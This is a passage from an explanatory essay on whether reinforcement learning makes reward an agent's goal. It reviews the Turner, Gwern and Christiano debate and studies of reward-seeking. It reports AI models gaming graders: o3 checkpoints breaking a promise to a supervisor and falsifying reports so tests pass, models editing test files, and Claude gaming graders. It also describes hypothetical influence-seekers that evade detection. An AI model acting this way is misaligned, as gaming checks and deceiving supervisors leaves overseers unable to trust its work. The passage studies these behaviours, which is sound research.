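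The restriction leaves out systems that plan. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the dispute, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Gwern's main example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Suppose the network gives a high value to winning the opponent's queen, but taking the queen allows checkmate three moves later. AlphaZero takes the queen if its search is shallow, but if the search is deep enough to reach the checkmate, it finds the actual reward for losing, −1, and chooses another move. Searching deeper therefore reduces the effect of the network's errors on which move AlphaZero chooses.

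Turner replied that AlphaZero's search depends on the network's learned estimates, so the whole system may pursue something that was previously correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. He agreed that a system would optimize reward if most of its power came from searching directly for reward, as AIXI does. Gwern is right about what happens with unlimited search, but AlphaZero's search is far more limited, as Turner points out.

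But even unlimited search would not make AlphaZero a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. The reward in its search is the result of the game, and its model of chess contains only the board and the rules, so its search cannot include plans for getting the reward without winning. A planner whose model also included the computer that records the score could evaluate such plans.

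## Whether training can still produce agents that pursue reward

Turner explained how training could produce an agent that wants something other than reward. Several critics doubted that such an agent would stay that way, because training keeps favouring whatever scores higher. Their objections concern only Drexler's claim about what trained agents pursue.

### Aiming at reward scores higher

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano objects that training pushes systems that understand the world well toward aiming at reward. Like the robot that sometimes gets a reward for sweeping trash under a rug, such a system can score higher by aiming at reward than by trying to complete the task.

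The update rule from the earlier worked example shows roughly how strong this pressure is. Suppose a robot handles each job either by doing the task or by doing whatever will earn reward, and a single parameter sets the probability of each. In 5 jobs out of 100, only the second approach earns the reward of 1. The two approaches earn the same on the rest, so aiming at reward earns 0.05 more per job on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, a robot that starts by aiming at reward on 1% of its jobs takes about 22,000 jobs to reach 50%. A robot that starts at 0.01% takes about 2 million, and one that starts at zero never changes.

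Steven Byrnes replied that an agent's goal may become fixed before training gets that far. Early in training, reward may accompany the finished task almost every time, so the agent could end up wanting to finish the task, to get reward, or some of both. If it mostly wants to finish the task and understands its situation, it can avoid trying actions that would teach it to want reward. Richard Ngo added that the agent need not avoid these actions deliberately, because training always leaves some behaviour untried and other goals can form in the meantime.

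Christiano thought this would work only if the reward matched the finished task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, described when something like that condition might hold. If an agent can get reward without doing the task only by seizing control of the reward signal, it has just one opportunity to avoid. But a model trained on human ratings can't avoid encountering the rater's errors in its ordinary work, and it can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most. Byrnes granted this, other things being equal, but said that other parts of a training method, such as regularization, could still favour a different policy. Christiano's argument is stronger for language models, where small grading errors are common.

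### Showing the agent its reward

Turner had written that he knew of no tight mechanistic story in which a very capable agent comes to optimize mainly for reward, and that he would love to hear one. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, offered one in the comments, in which the developer gives the agent its reward as an input. A curious agent wonders what the number is, notices that it varies with its own behaviour, and considers trying to raise it. The agent may decide against trying. But a slightly different agent that decided to try would collect more reward, so training would push the parameters toward trying.

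Quintin Pope replied that an RL algorithm strengthens what the agent has tried and doesn't calculate how much reward a different agent would have received. Matthew Gray, another commenter, disagreed. He argued that if some parameter already governs how much the agent's choices depend on reward, the update will increase that parameter.

The two-weight robot shows that both are partly right. If it could see its reward, it would probably predict reward often, so its weight on predicted reward would grow. But a robot that has never pressed the reward button gets no update from pressing it. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that an untried action can still become more likely as a side effect of training on similar ones, and that RL algorithms are largely designed to explore enough. Pope's reply is therefore a stronger reason to expect reward-seeking to start late than to expect it never to start.

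### Models that already know about reward

Before RL, language models go through pretraining, where they learn to predict enormous amounts of human text, including text about reward, grading and AI training. Turner did not take this into account in his comparison with the blue room. In 2025 he conceded that he had not understood that pretraining would allow thoughts about reward early in RL, and wrote that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". He considers the question empirical. In the calculation above, pretraining could move a model from near zero to 1%.

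The variety of tasks may also matter. Turner noted in 2022 that if an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens only its own specialized skills, but every task could strengthen a habit of asking what will earn reward. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

### A test for reward-seeking

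Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models directly for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward out of habit, without representing its grader, does not count as reward-seeking. The degree can vary with the setting, so a model might seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

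As with the trash robot, a test has to separate the reward from the task. Telling a model in the prompt that the grader rewards something other than what the users want doesn't work well. When Højmark and colleagues tried this on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the model treated the conflict as a test and submitted code in the users' preferred style.

They therefore used further training to change the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides, about different parties' preferences in code. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to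 imitate. If the first copy then wrote comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%, the shift toward the grader would be 80 percentage points.

The preferences have to be opposed because when the researchers gave models only one party's preference in early trials, the models inferred that everyone else shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started writing them.

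To check the method, Højmark and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party in every case. The grader-pleasing version shifted 81 points toward the grader's preference when users wanted the opposite. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training and note that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that comparisons between versions of one model are more trustworthy than any single reading.

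### Promises and graders in the o3 run

The main results come from checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI supplied them from the RL run that built up the capabilities of its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish a coding task. In the documents for this test, the grader favors either honesty or task completion, and OpenAI's leadership favors the other.

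A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues often compare rates in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to about 4.2 at the late one. The late checkpoint sometimes reasoned explicitly about the grader. In one transcript, it concluded that keeping its promise would make the unit tests fail and that the grader would therefore mark it down, and then it made the promise and broke it.

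Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which led the model to leave the task unfinished even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted it done. The model chose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, which is very nearly the choice Turner uses to define a reward optimizer. Some of the drop may have occurred because the documents made honesty more prominent, but both sets did this, so it doesn't explain the 78-point difference between the two late copies.

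The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports. On questions of coding style, the models' average preference for the grader also rose during training, across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, while their relative preference among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and the promise task, but results were mixed on two of the other sets.

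Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with flawed tests. These models had learned to earn reward by editing the test files. On one style choice in short Python tasks, this training raised the mean shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

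These results count against Drexler's third claim, at least as a general rule. They are consistent with his claim about the training system, which worked as he described. They don't test whether reward is utility, because the documents changed which behaviour earns reward but not how much reward it earns.

The evidence is limited even for the third claim. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training and came from a single RL run, and most of the tasks were short coding problems. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for. Most importantly, the method does not distinguish a model that wants reward for itself from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid modification. If the o3 checkpoints wanted reward only as a means, they would still be pursuing it, but Drexler's sentence that rewards "are not sources of value for agents" could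 still be literally true of them.

### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a similar tendency early in training, when the model sometimes speculated about graders in tasks that did not mention one. When asked to add a post to a business's scheduling tool, it listed what "the grader probably checks". In another task, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set earlier and did not ask the user what to do. Anthropic saw no clear cases of this in the final model.

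Anthropic also searched for awareness of a grader that the model never put into words. Its researchers sampled tens of thousands of RL episodes. At fifty points in each episode, a second network translated the model's internal activity into short descriptions, and a classifier searched these for mentions of a grader. In around 5% of episodes, they found awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic calls these findings preliminary and does not trust the method to give precise rates.

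A model can know that a grader exists without working to please it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a test of whether this awareness affects behaviour. Researchers studied an earlier or otherwise different version of the model on coding tasks. Grader awareness rose during training, mainly on tasks with AI graders that a model could exploit. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern linked to this awareness, the model earned less reward. It was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions, but its solutions stayed largely the same.

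Anticipating a grader did cause some of the rewarded behaviour, but mostly superficial behaviour. This awareness was also low in Anthropic's internal coding sessions. When the researchers edited training prompts to resemble real use, the same habits became rarer although awareness fell only modestly, so something else must contribute to them. Anthropic did not test whether strengthening this awareness makes the model cheat more. The Claude evidence on Drexler's third claim is much milder than the o3 evidence. It indicates that expected grading influences what these models do, but it does not show that reward is their main goal.

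### The agent that ran past the coin

An older result favours Drexler and Turner. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which Højmark and colleagues cite as a famous case, a game-playing agent was supposed to learn to collect a coin, which earned it reward, but it learned to run to the right through the level instead. Its behaviour looked correct in training, where running right evidently tended to earn the reward too.

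Turner's account of credit assignment would predict this result, which supports the third claim for that agent, since it pursued neither the reward nor the coin. But the agent had never read about rewards or graders, so it had no concept of reward to aim at. Language models can pick up similar habits. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might learn to always mark difficult tests to be skipped, without generally aiming for whatever the grader scores highly. The coin experiment is a good reason to reject the view that reward automatically becomes an agent's goal, but it is weak evidence about how often reward becomes the goal of a pretrained model.

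### Goals close to reward

An agent might also pursue something closely linked to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes agents that aim at reward or at another step in the causal chain from a high score to a model's deployment. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. Another kind cares only about the return that follows its current action. An influence-seeker wants developers to select and deploy it, and will give up reward if that helps.

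Redwood Research finds these goals plausible for the same reasons as reward-seeking. Each is a single, simple goal that applies to every task, so training can strengthen it on all of them. None requires the extra reasoning of an agent that behaves well in training only to serve a long-term plan. If that extra reasoning is never useful in training, it may disappear and leave a simple desire to be selected. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that agents with any of these goals will arise, and expects real agents to have mixed motives.

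Training can even penalize wanting reward. PPO, the algorithm mentioned earlier, limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Suppose, to simplify, that any return above 1 has the same effect as a return of 1. An agent can take a certain return of 1 or a one-in-five chance of 10. If it values reward, it takes the gamble, which is worth 2 on average. But a win strengthens the agent's choice no more than the certain return would have, and it happens only a fifth of the time. Training therefore favours the certain return, five to one. This supports Drexler's second claim, because a larger reward need not have a larger effect on the agent, even within a single task. Redwood Research suggests that such training could favour influence-seekers, or agents that want reward but care little about its size.

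The difference between these goals affects whether developers can detect them. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers will then never deploy it. An influence-seeker would decline. Developers who keep training against visible reward-seeking could therefore end up with an influence-seeker they can't easily detect. Højmark and colleagues' measure might not distinguish the two, because an influence-seeker would also please the grader if it expected this to get it deployed.

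An influence-seeker would fit Drexler's claim that trained agents do not pursue reward, but that would not make it safer. It also challenges his later essay, in which he expects no drive to survive by default because developers select systems for how well they perform tasks. Developers also choose which models to deploy and which to retrain, so a model that wants to be deployed has a reason to perform those tasks well.
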